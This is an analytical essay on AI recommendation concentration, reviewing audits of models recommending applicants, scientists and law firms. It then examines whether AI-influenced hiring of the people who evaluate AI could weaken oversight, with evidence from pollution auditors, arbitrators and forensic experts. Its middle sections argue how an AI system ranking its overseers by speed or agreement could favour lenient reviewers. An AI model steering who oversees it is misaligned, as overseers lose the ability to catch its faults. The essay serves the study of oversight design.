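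The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training. If each of the ten models had decided by coin toss, it would be about 1%. Most of the rise seems to come from the models getting better at matching skills and experience to the job, as an employer would want, so they agreed more about who was the stronger applicant. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Although age was assigned at random, 20.1% of applicants over 45 were excluded, compared with 14.5% of those under 35.

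*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger overlap in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. A surprising outcome increases every forecaster's error, and two people who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

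Hedden and Raghavan argue that shared errors needn't leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. An applicant the first employer rejects may be next on the list when the second one hires. A shared algorithm changes who goes without a job, and may or may not be harder on a particular group. It could also make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine.

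This reply is strong for ordinary jobs, where each person fills one post. It is weaker for consultants, lawyers and others who serve many clients, because 90 clients could hire 90 different experts or all hire the same three. It also does little for a good candidate who is always among the ten left out, which could happen if every employer used the same ranking year after year.

### Which scientists the models name

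In three audits, all titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, researchers asked language models to recommend scientists and checked the names against publication records. The evidence is useful because these records cover millions of scientists, including those the models never recommend.

*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) asked six open models to name physicists three times a day for a month. The requests were for the most influential physicists, specialists in two fields, people active in the 1950s or the 2000s, early-career and senior researchers, and people similar to a given scientist. When asked for influential physicists, specialists or people active in a given decade, most models named real physicists more than 80% of the time. But fewer than 75% of the people they recommended for a decade had been active in it, and even the best model got the career stage right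 only slightly more than half the time.

The models favoured people who were already well known. When asked for the top five physicists, senior researchers or people similar to a famous scientist, they often recommended scientists who ranked above the 78th percentile for publications, citations and related measures. About half of one model's recommendations were Nobel laureates. The models also over-represented researchers based in the United States, who made up 30% of the physicists in the database but more than half of the recommendations for every kind of request.

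A request for the most influential physicists ought to return famous names, so part of this concentration is correct. Most of the models also did worse when asked for early-career researchers, which is more worrying because a user who specifically wants a newcomer may not get one.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, extended the physics audit to 22 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models, and tried several remedies. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, then tested 43 models on six subjects, from biology to sociology. In 928,800 queries, they varied the language, the country, the user's role, the seniority of the person wanted and the number of names requested. About 86% of the answers were usable, and the researchers compared the names with records of 6.7 million researchers.

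The table combines the remedies that Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried with two further comparisons from Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues.

| Change | What got better | What got worse or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| More randomness in the model's answers | Very little | Lists were less stable and less often usable, and the people on them were no more varied |
| Asking for equal numbers of men and women | Gender diversity | Fewer of the names belonged to real physicists |
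| Letting the model search the web | Slightly more real physicists in some tests | Gender and ethnic diversity fell, and fewer lists were usable |
| Asking for ten names instead of one | A wider range of publication and citation counts | The share of people in the right field fell by about 42 percentage points |
| Using a larger or commercial model | Usually more accurate names | Hardly any change in how representative the names were |

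Randomness mostly shuffled similar people, so it did little to reduce concentration. Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest as an explanation that web search may have favoured people with the most visible web pages. None of their remedies made the lists both more accurate and more representative of physicists as a whole.

Longer lists are the most natural way to give more people a chance, so the loss of accuracy matters most there. If a journalist asks for ten sociologists and several work in other fields, the list gives those people visibility without helping the journalist. Part of the gain in variety is also automatic, because a list of one name can't be varied.

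The choice of model made little difference to who appeared. In the analysis by Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues, it accounted for only 2% to 7% of the explained variation in four measures of how diverse and representative the lists were. The country in the prompt often mattered more. When the prompt placed the user in Japan, the models returned the most cited scientists and the least varied group by ethnicity and country.

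All three audits recorded which scientists the AI systems recommended. They didn't track whether those scientists then got more invitations, jobs or grants.

### Three assistants and 19,692 law firms

The best evidence against a single shared ranking comes from recommendations of lawyers. CLM Sequoia's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Google AI Mode Rarely Recommend the Same Law Firms* reports on 3,200 questions covering 100 US metropolitan areas and 32 areas of law. One, for example, asked for a personal injury lawyer in Orlando. In July 2026, the researchers asked each of the three assistants every question once and recorded the websites it cited.

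The three assistants cited 19,692 law firms, but only 578 (2.9%) appeared in the answers of all three. On the 2,566 questions where every assistant cited at least one firm, all three put the same firm first 24 times. ChatGPT and Claude were the pair that agreed most often, with the same first choice 8.8% of the time. Most of the firms were local, and 15,308 appeared in only one city.

CLM Sequoia belongs to a marketing agency that sells online visibility to law firms. It has an interest in telling them that success on ChatGPT won't carry over to Claude or Google, because a firm that believes this may pay for help with all three. That interest doesn't make the counts wrong. But the report goes too far in claiming that firms recommended by ChatGPT are no more likely than chance to be recommended by Google AI Mode, because it doesn't give the rate expected by chance. In a city with 100 suitable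 firms, two assistants choosing at random would put the same firm first 1% of the time, well below the 8.8% for ChatGPT and Claude.

Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since chatbots' answers vary and this study asked each question only once. For the same reason, the study can't show whether ChatGPT sends its users in Orlando to many different firms or nearly all of them to one.

Even so, the results contrast sharply with the résumé tests, most likely because the assistants read different sources. In the résumé tests, every model judged the same documents. When looking for lawyers, Claude cited the directory Avvo in 87.1% of its answers, while Google AI Mode did so in 5.4%. Google AI Mode cited Super Lawyers in 62.8%, and Claude never did. Models with similar judgement can still make different choices if they start from different lists. If they all relied on the same directory, much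 of this variety could disappear.

Agreement also varied by area of law. All three assistants cited at least one of the same firms for 45.2% of the questions about corporate lawyers, 32.0% of those about car accidents, and none of those about estate planning. A few firms were cited widely. The 578 firms that all three assistants cited received 18.2% of the law-firm citations, and one of them, HKM Employment Attorneys, was cited for 56 metropolitan areas.

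### What limits concentration

Working hours set the firmest limit on how much work one expert can take. If a family doctor can take 20 new patients a month and an assistant recommends her to 1,000 people that month, at least 980 will have to go elsewhere. An assistant that can see her calendar will move on to the next doctor once she is full, but one that can't will keep sending people to her, wasting their time before the work spreads to other doctors.

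The limit is weaker when a lot of work can be done under one name. A law firm can hire more lawyers, and a consultant can have assistants or AI tools write most of a report. In the simulation by Chiu and colleagues, the workers with the best reputations got a disproportionate share of the work when each worker could do many jobs at once.

Specialisation spread the work more evenly. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when one worker gets nearly everything. The coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score. A platform that gives lawyers separate ratings for divorce and tax would probably spread the work more than one that gives each lawyer a single score, though this test also used simulated workers.

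Popular experts can also raise their fees, which sends some clients to cheaper ones. The models in the physician audit responded to price, but not enough to cancel out a better rating. On average, they were slightly more likely to pick a doctor with 4.7 stars who charged $190 than one with 4.3 stars who charged $90. Higher fees may therefore spread the work among more experts while a few still earn much of the income.

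Distance also limits concentration, since most people want a dentist or a divorce lawyer nearby. It doesn't protect people who work online, such as translators, software testers and those who grade AI answers, because a single ranking could cover all of them worldwide.

Human referral is concentrated too. People recommend whoever they have heard of, and Barolo and colleagues note that traditional search tools for scientists rely mainly on citation counts, which favour established researchers. The three audits compared the models' choices with scientists in general, not with the people a colleague would have suggested. A model could favour famous people and still choose from a wider group than a professor who always calls the same few friends.

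But different professors have different friends. Human employers' biases also vary a lot from company to company, according to research that Bone and colleagues cite. An applicant who meets a prejudiced employer may therefore find a fairer one elsewhere, unless both employers have switched to models with the same bias.

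## Whether experts chosen by AI can oversee AI independently

A model's bias in choosing experts matters more when their job is to check AI systems, because software similar to the systems being checked may then influence who looks for their faults. If a biased model passes over a good accountant, the accountant loses some work, but the clients can usually find another.

An overseer can be independent in three ways:

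- Independent income means that the overseer's pay and future work don't depend on the party they check.
- Independent errors mean that the overseer doesn't tend to miss the same faults as the AI system or the other overseers.
- An independent view means that the AI system can't steer the overseer's judgement by choosing what to show.

An overseer can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. Suppose a health ministry gives an inspector a permanent job checking software that reads chest scans. Her income is independent because the software's maker can't change her salary. But she learned to read scans from examples the software had labelled, so she overlooks the same faint tumours it does, and her errors aren't independent. Her view isn't independent either, because the software picks which scans she sees and prints its verdict above each one. A higher salary wouldn't fix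 either problem. A freelancer who trained elsewhere and works alone from the raw scans, but is paid by the maker by the day, has independent errors and an independent view but not an independent income.

### What the overseer gets to see

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and sends a reviewer the 100 it is least confident about. If those 100 include 20 of the wrong answers and she catches 90% of the errors she sees, she catches 18, or 36% of the total. She catches so few because the system was more confident about the other 30 wrong answers and didn't send them to her.

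*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, concludes that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on appointing competent people. Its experiment tested one model on one task and didn't observe any reviewers' decisions, so it can't show how many errors reviewers miss in practice.

Seeing the system's answer first can also make experts less accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Some tools therefore require people to give their own judgment first. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), for example, presents document-evaluation software that hides its assessment until the reviewer has finished theirs, then shows the two side by side. This keeps the software's assessment from influencing the reviewer's, but it doesn't help with documents that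 never reach the reviewer.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers check every output and each misses 20% of the faults. Together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same faults, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12% of the faults (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). That is 120 out of 1,000, compared with 40 if their errors were independent. The second reviewer would catch only 40% of what the first one missed, instead of 80%.

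Two reviewers can make the same errors because some faults are hard for everyone to spot, because the reviewers trained on the same material, or because both quietly ask a chatbot. Using two different chatbots may not help much, since different language models often give the same wrong answer.

### The argument for concern

The worry about letting AI systems choose their overseers can be set out in four steps:

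1. An AI system, or one like it, influences who gets the job of checking it.
2. Its ranking rewards things that tend to go with approval, such as speed, few disputes and agreement with the AI.
3. Strict experts therefore get less work, or learn to be lenient.
4. As a result, the checking gets weaker.

A rating scheme that looks sensible to its designers could be enough to make an AI system choose lenient overseers, even if the system doesn't want them. But each step in this argument could fail, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

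### How AI helps hire the people who evaluate AI

The closest real example is Mercor, a company that supplies specialists to AI developers. Some of them write difficult questions and ideal answers, while others grade chatbots' replies. Mercor says on a recruitment site that it trains models to predict how well someone will do a job "better than a human can" and that all of the top five AI labs use its technology. It reports that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge, which draws on interviews with more than 30 people who do such work.

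An applicant to Mercor uploads a résumé and talks to an AI interviewer. Mercor says the interviewer bases its questions on the résumé and the job description, then transcribes and evaluates the answers. Software compares candidates for each role using their résumés, interviews and public profiles, and recommends some of them to companies. Human contractors sometimes assess the interviews or the matches, but Mercor uses their feedback to improve its models and never to make hiring decisions. For one advertised role, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, which pays $50 to $60 an hour for work on benchmarking AI models, applicants have a three-minute conversation with the AI interviewer, followed by a brief paid assessment.

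Once people start work, a program called Insightful tracks their time, takes a few screenshots an hour and collects other signs of activity. Mercor checks these records for idle time, shared accounts and prohibited use of AI, and can cut people's pay, remove them from projects or suspend their accounts. According to Insightful's advertisement *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling*, the program also helps manage performance by showing how Mercor's top 10% of performers work so that managers can get everyone else to copy them. The advertisement doesn't explain what makes someone a top performer.

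People, rather than software, seem to decide whom to remove. Mercor's listed warning signs are missed deadlines and work that is poor or needs several revisions, combined with poor communication. The project lead may offer a trial period first. If the project team then removes someone, Mercor's support staff can't overturn the decision.

At Mercor, nobody moves to a new project automatically when one ends. They can apply again, or they may receive what the company calls an instant offer. The hiring team sends these offers to people whose profiles a team member finds or whom software has marked as prequalified based on match scores, availability, and earlier interviews and assessments. A project ending doesn't count against anyone unless there was a problem with performance or fraud. *Project Offboarding*, from another supplier, Turing, sets out a similar rule that people who have left a project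 can't return to it.

Several parties set the criteria. The client's needs largely determine a project's length and the hours people can work, the project team judges their performance, and Mercor designs the matching software. Mercor also collects written feedback from client companies, and it earns a margin on an expert's pay only after placing that expert. A reposted advertisement for an engineer at Mercor links the quality of the matching system directly to revenue, hiring speed and the share of jobs filled. A company that depends on repeat business has a reason to send clients the kind of people they liked last time, though none of this shows that the software prefers lenient graders.

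So AI influences who gets to evaluate AI, though people still make many of the decisions. This isn't a case of an AI system choosing its own overseers, because Mercor ranks the experts with its own recommendation models, not the model they will grade. But Mercor doesn't name the model that runs its AI interviewer in its account of these practices, and that model could in principle come from one of the labs that buy the work. The experts also have less power than an auditor, because they can give a chatbot's answer a low grade but can't stop the chatbot's release.

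An agent that hired a tester on RentAHuman to check the agent's own code would be a clearer case of an AI choosing its own overseer, but most of the jobs there are unskilled.

### What the ratings reward

iMerit, another supplier of experts for AI training, publishes its rating scheme. iMerit's *Performance and Scholar Ratings* lists five categories: productivity, task proficiency, communication, availability and overall behaviour. Human team leads give most of the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who consistently get 4 or 5 have priority for new projects, while iMerit typically doesn't invite back those who average below 3.0 in several categories until they improve. Task proficiency covers the quality of the work, but no category counts the faults someone found.

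Productivity is the category most likely to hurt strict reviewers, because iMerit compares each person's output with that of their peers. Suppose approving an answer takes four minutes, documenting a fault takes twelve, and two answers in ten are faulty. A reviewer who catches half the faults needs 48 minutes for ten answers, while one who catches 90% needs a little over 54, about 13% longer. In iMerit's scheme, a strict reviewer who scored low on productivity but high in the other categories would probably get more work, but might lose priority for the best projects.

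Agreement with the AI system would be a worse criterion. Suppose reviewers pass or fail answers that an AI grader has already judged, and the grader is right 90% of the time. One reviewer works alone and is right 95% of the time, whatever the AI's verdict. Another copies the AI. A third works alone but is careless and is right 80% of the time.

| Reviewer | Agrees with the AI | Right overall | Catches the AI's errors |
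|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, works alone | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Copies the AI | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Careless, works alone | 74% | 80% | 80% |

Ranking people by how often they agree with the AI puts the person who copies it first, though the copier catches none of its errors. The ranking may look reasonable because it also puts the careful reviewer ahead of the careless one. Even a test with known answers ranks the copier above the careless reviewer, who would catch far more of the AI's errors. With only 50 test cases, the copier would also match or beat the careful reviewer about one time in five. To tell the copier from the reviewers reliably, an employer has to look at cases the AI got wrong.

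*Trust Score & Worker Levels*, the documentation of a small labelling platform, describes a score based on how often a worker's labels match the final consensus. The score affects which tasks workers get and how much their labels count towards later consensus, so people who agree with the majority gain more influence over what counts as correct. The platform compares workers with each other rather than with an AI system, but if most of them relied on the same chatbot, someone who spotted its mistakes would lose points.

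Other companies check answers against a key. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post on Qure.ai's engineering blog, explains that agreement between annotators can't show whether they are right, because a mistake that three of them share looks like consensus, so Qure.ai built hidden answer keys. Centaur Labs' *Performance measurement* describes scoring labellers against the correct label and averaging their scores over the last 20 to 50 cases. HumanSignal's *Quality Standards and Performance Expectations* lists accuracy, consistency and adherence to guidelines, and HumanSignal lets people appeal judgments of their work that they think are unfair.

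Some evidence suggests that strict human reviewers and AI graders disagree. Label Studio reports that in an evaluation of a health assistant for the US National Institutes of Health, human reviewers graded more strictly than AI judges, especially on whether evidence supported the answers. If the project had ranked its reviewers by agreement with the AI judges, the strictest would probably have come out near the bottom. There is no sign that it did so, and the account comes from a company with a commercial interest in human evaluation.

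AI developers often have good reason to want strict graders, since training on bad answers makes a model worse. Mercor's *Incentive Structures* advises labs to start with hourly pay, because people paid per task rush and choose easy tasks. It argues that saving 10% on each training example isn't worth the risk of retraining a model. But it also recommends monitoring each annotator's efficiency and dealing with obvious outliers, who could include the most careful annotators.

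Some of the work rewards criticism directly. Dzieza describes projects where people have to write "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. The argument that AI-run hiring leads to lenient checking is therefore weak where a lab pays people to find faults it can learn from. It is stronger where finding a fault delays a launch or blocks a payment, because the client is then worse off when the reviewer is right.

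### How the pool changes

Suppose the ranking does favour lenient reviewers. At first, half the reviewers are strict and catch 90% of the faults in an AI system's work, and half are lenient and catch 50%, so the average is 70%. After each round, strict reviewers are rehired at half the rate of lenient ones. The table shows the average catch rate in two cases, one where only reviewers from the previous round get work and one where newcomers, half of them strict, fill the empty places. The last column assumes that 80% of lenient reviewers and 40% of strict ones return each round.

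| Rounds of rehiring | Lenient reviewers per strict one, without newcomers | Average catch rate without newcomers | Average catch rate with newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 2 | 63% | 66% |
| 2 | 4 | 58% | 64% |
| 3 | 8 | 54% | 62% |

Selection alone causes this, without any bad intentions. After three rounds, the average reviewer misses about 46% of faults instead of 30%. Newcomers slow the decline and eventually stop it at 60%. A selector that distrusts people without a track record would therefore lose some of this protection.

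These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the gap in rehiring rates. If strict reviewers were rehired at 90% of the rate of lenient ones, the average after three rounds without newcomers would still be 67%. Nobody seems to have published the real gap for people who evaluate AI. A company like Mercor could estimate it by comparing how often its experts are rehired with how many errors they catch on test cases.

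### How people change

Reviewers may also change their behaviour to keep their jobs. Suppose all the strict reviewers start letting doubtful cases through and catch 70% of faults instead of 90%. The average catch rate falls from 70% to 60% before anyone has left. If this leniency raises their rehiring rate to three quarters of the lenient reviewers' rate, and no newcomers join, the average after three rounds is 56%. That is only slightly better than the 54% from selection alone, even though more of the strict reviewers keep their jobs.

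Interviews republished by 凤凰网 show that fear of removal changes how people work. Chris, a television writer who trained AI through Mercor, noticed that people who mentioned on Slack that a task had run over time were gone the next day. He began turning off the monitoring program while he read instructions so that he would look faster, and he kept working unpaid when he went over the time limit. A retail specialist had to write requests that a model couldn't handle. After the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her requests so that the model would fail.

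These accounts come from only a few people and concern speed, not leniency. Still, the retail specialist's case shows how pressure on income can damage experts' independence in another way, by leading them to rely on chatbots. Her client was paying for a human's knowledge of where models go wrong, but some of the ideas came from a chatbot. If a grader under the same pressure asked a chatbot to check another chatbot's answer, the grader's errors would probably overlap more with those of the chatbot being graded.

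Workers may find it hard to learn exactly what a platform rewards. In a passage that Longreads quotes, Dzieza writes of each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Workers also usually don't know which AI company the work is for, so they can't easily tailor their grades to please it. That weakens the incentive to be lenient, though people who don't know the rules may decide it is safest not to cause trouble.

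Experiments on auditors, arbitrators and expert witnesses offer better evidence on whether experts are lenient toward whoever chose them, but the selectors in those experiments were human.

### Whether the checking gets weaker

The review process doesn't have to get weaker when the average reviewer gets worse. After the three rounds of selection without newcomers, two reviewers per output would together catch about 79% of faults if their errors were independent. That is more than the single reviewer caught at the start, though paying two reviewers costs twice as much. If both reviewers missed exactly the same faults, the second would add nothing. A ranking that rewards agreement could therefore weaken review both by removing strict reviewers and by leaving people who make the same mistakes.

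The decline is also hard to notice. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors a month, and its reviewers' average catch rate falls from 70% to 54%. Reported errors then fall from 700 to 540 a month. A manager who looked only at the reports might conclude that the system had improved by more than a fifth, and might then cut the number of reviewers.

Planting known faults gives a more reliable measure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, proposes measuring how many planted faults each reviewer catches without help. It also suggests recording how often reviewers disagree with the machine when they have to judge first. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing it. Repeating the planted-fault test would help separate the two effects. If the average catch rate falls while each person's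 rate stays the same, the pool has changed. If individuals' rates fall, their behaviour may have changed, though fatigue or harder faults could also explain the drop.

### Choosing the choosers

Having a separate system choose a model's overseers removes any motive the model might have to favour lenient people, but the decline in the table didn't depend on a motive. A separate system that ranked reviewers by speed and agreement would produce the same result, and it could share the first model's blind spots. *Beyond accuracy* warns that agreement between different configurations of one model family isn't independent evidence. Random assignment goes further because it chooses reviewers without ranking them.

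A company could also tell the selector to prefer strict reviewers. If the selector rehired them at twice the rate of lenient ones, the average catch rate in the same example would rise from 70% to 77%, 82% and then 86% over three rounds. I find this the most promising of the replies because selective rehiring, which causes the damage, can also undo it.

Good critics are hard to recognise. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault but is no use, so a fair test would mix planted faults with answers known to be correct, and count both missed faults and false alarms. Someone has to prepare those cases and keep them secret from the reviewers and from the system they check. This remedy also depends on who controls the criteria, because the company can change its instructions when strict reviewers start to delay a product.

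Firms already choose the people who check their work. They appoint their own auditors and employ their own software testers, and a manager who dislikes bad news can stop hiring people who bring it. An AI selector might well do better than such a manager, so it should be compared with the people who would otherwise choose, who may have stronger reasons to favor a particular verdict. But an AI system can apply one set of criteria to thousands of people, using detailed records of their speed and past work. While a manager's bias affects one team, a flawed ranking at a large supplier could therefore affect the evaluation of several labs' models at once.

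### The missing experiment

A literature search found no experiment in which an AI system chose its own overseers and researchers then measured how well those people checked it. The search mostly returned frameworks for organising oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), for instance, includes a detailed example of people overseeing software that scores job applicants from recorded interviews, but the example doesn't cover software that hires its own overseers.

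The experiment wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could recruit a few hundred reviewers, measure how many planted faults each one catches, and randomly divide them into two groups. An AI agent would choose whom to rehire in one group, and researchers would choose by lottery in the other. If the agent kept reviewers who had caught fewer faults from the start, that would be a selection effect. If reviewers grew more lenient over time in the agent's group but not in the lottery group, that would suggest an incentive effect.

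The researchers could also vary whose work the reviewers check. If an agent kept strict reviewers when they checked another company's model but dropped them when they checked its own work, a better rating scheme alone might not fix the problem.

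## Evidence from professions where the judged party picks the judge

People and companies already choose experts under similar arrangements. Factories hire the auditors who measure their pollution, brokerage firms help choose the arbitrators who rule on complaints against them, and lawyers hire the psychologists who assess defendants. Researchers have measured how experts' answers are affected when their next job may depend on someone who prefers a particular answer.

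### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. In the usual system, the factory chooses a certified auditor, agrees a price and pays. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler exhaust, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator.

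Before their study, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues asked the auditors, the factories and the regulator about the audit reports, and all agreed that the reports were unreliable. This was despite safeguards that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could take at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Prices also suggested that the reports were unreliable, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were apparently writing down readings they had never taken.

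The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010:

- Each of these factories had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- The auditor got a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the factory.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
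- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had not been warned that this could happen. The table compares the two systems at that point. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

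| | Factory hired the auditor | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to the repeat visits | 19% | 14% |

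Under the usual system, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The changed system cut that to around 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far too many particle readings just under the limit.

Some of the false readings made factories look dirtier than they were. The repeat visits found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, as well as more dirty ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. So the auditors often hadn't taken a reading at all, rather than taking one and misreporting it to the regulator.

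The factories responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the changed system than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the improvement was in waste water. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average reduction is partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though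 the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Auditors volunteered for the changed system, so it might simply have attracted more honest ones. The researchers could check this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm passed readings about 18 percentage points less often at factories it had been assigned than at factories that had hired it. Since the firm was the same in both cases, this looks like an effect of incentives. A firm could have sent different teams to the two groups of factories, but that would also have been a response to the incentives.

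The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show what random assignment would have done alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still save money by making up the readings. Checks are less effective if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. And auditors who got a higher fee with no checks could keep the extra money instead of spending it on better audits.

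The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution in the changed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at the factories that still hired them, which suggests fear of a check helps even when the client controls the job.

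The researchers estimate that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also measured only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that did the checking might have started to collude with the auditors.

### Arbitrators who need the next case

Almost every American who opens an account with a broker agrees to settle disputes through arbitration instead of in court. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, runs the process. For each seat on a panel, a computer draws a random list of names, which for many years had ten. The customer and the firm can each strike up to four names without giving a reason, and they rank the rest. The person with the best combined ranking gets the case. An arbitrator earns at least $1,200 for a typical case, but nothing for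 appearing on a list.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 4,700 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others who heard similar cases in the same place and period. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded customers 14 percentage points less of what they had claimed, a difference of $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

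The researchers could explain 19% of the variation in awards without knowing who the arbitrator was, and 55% when they knew. Some of that increase is accidental because there were thousands of arbitrators. When the researchers shuffled the arbitrators randomly among the cases, they could still explain 37%. But the differences between arbitrators don't seem to be due only to chance. Arbitrators whom a financial firm had once fired tended to award customers more, and those who had faced customer complaints tended to award less.

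For 536 cases, the researchers could see every arbitrator on the random list. Those who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average ones. The type of case is unlikely to explain this difference, because the candidates were on the same list for the same dispute. The pattern was weaker across all the arbitrators in the data, where those one standard deviation friendlier to the industry got about 8.5% more cases.

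The firms probably have an advantage because they know the arbitrators and the customers don't. A brokerage firm goes through arbitration repeatedly and may keep an internal "strike list" of arbitrators to reject, while most customers go through it once. Customers who hired a lawyer specialising in these disputes got arbitrators who awarded about 8 points more than the arbitrators of customers who represented themselves. Before 2007 each side could strike as many names as it liked, and when FINRA limited this to four, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

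A simplified version of the process, without the ranking step, shows why information matters. Suppose the firm knows the records of all ten arbitrators on a list and the customer knows nothing. The firm strikes the four most generous to customers, and the customer strikes four at random. The four the firm struck have no chance of getting the case, and each of the other six has a one in six chance. If the customer knew the records too, the customer would strike the four harshest, and the two in the middle would each have an even chance.

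An arbitrator who wants work should therefore aim for the middle when both sides know the records, but lean towards the firm when only the firm does. Egan and colleagues built a model of this choice. Each arbitrator has a belief *b* about the fair award and decides to award *a*, which may be different. The arbitrator then tries to maximise

chance of selection × (fee − θ × |*a* − *b*|)

where θ measures how much the arbitrator minds departing from what seems fair. The seventh most generous-to-the-firm person on the list above has no chance of selection, but could gain a one in six chance by becoming slightly harsher than the sixth. The sixth then has the same reason to move, and so on. If arbitrators cared only about fees, they would all end up as harsh as possible. What stops them in the model is their sense of fairness. The researchers estimated its strength from the 2007 rule change, after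 which awards rose by about 5 points. On this estimate, an arbitrator would lower an award by one percentage point of the claim in return for $100 of extra income.

Under the existing system, customers got an average of 53% of what they claimed. The model predicts they would get 61% if neither side had any say in who heard the case, or about $60,000 more for the average customer. About 4.5 points of the 8-point difference come from firms striking the more generous arbitrators (a selection effect), and the other 3.5 come from arbitrators awarding less than they believe is fair to get work (an incentive effect).

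The evidence is stronger for the selection effect than for the incentive effect. The researchers observed the selection effect directly in who got the cases, but they had to infer the incentive effect from the model, because comparing arbitrators with each other can't show that all of them have drifted in the same direction. The estimate would change if, for instance, arbitrators value the contacts they make through the work as well as the fee.

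The model also predicts that doubling the fee would lower the average award by about 6 points, because arbitrators would have more to lose by displeasing the firms. Gujarat's auditors got a higher fee and became more honest, but the factories they audited could not take the fee away. Paying an overseer more could therefore help or harm independence, depending on who controls the overseer's next job.

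A more surprising prediction is that awards would rise by only about 1 point if arbitrators stopped caring about future work but firms kept their strikes. A probable reason is that arbitrators would differ more from one another if they all ruled as they thought fair, so firms would gain more by striking the generous ones. If so, persuading experts to be completely honest won't help much when the selector can still choose among them.

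Even a well-informed customer can't fully escape the problem. A specialist lawyer can strike names as skilfully as the firm does, but the arbitrators left on the list have already adjusted to a system in which most customers are uninformed.

### Forensic experts who believe they are on a side

In real trials, it is hard to tell whether experts lean towards the side that hired them because they were hired or because the lawyer looked for someone who already agreed. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) separated these explanations by deceiving 108 paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about who they were working for. The experts all reviewed the same offenders' files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

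The participants were experienced practitioners from several states. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they agreed to do some paid consulting in return for a two-day workshop on the relevant tests. They then scored offenders in four real cases on two widely used measures of how dangerous a person is. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than did those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was much larger on the more subjective measure, according to the association's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

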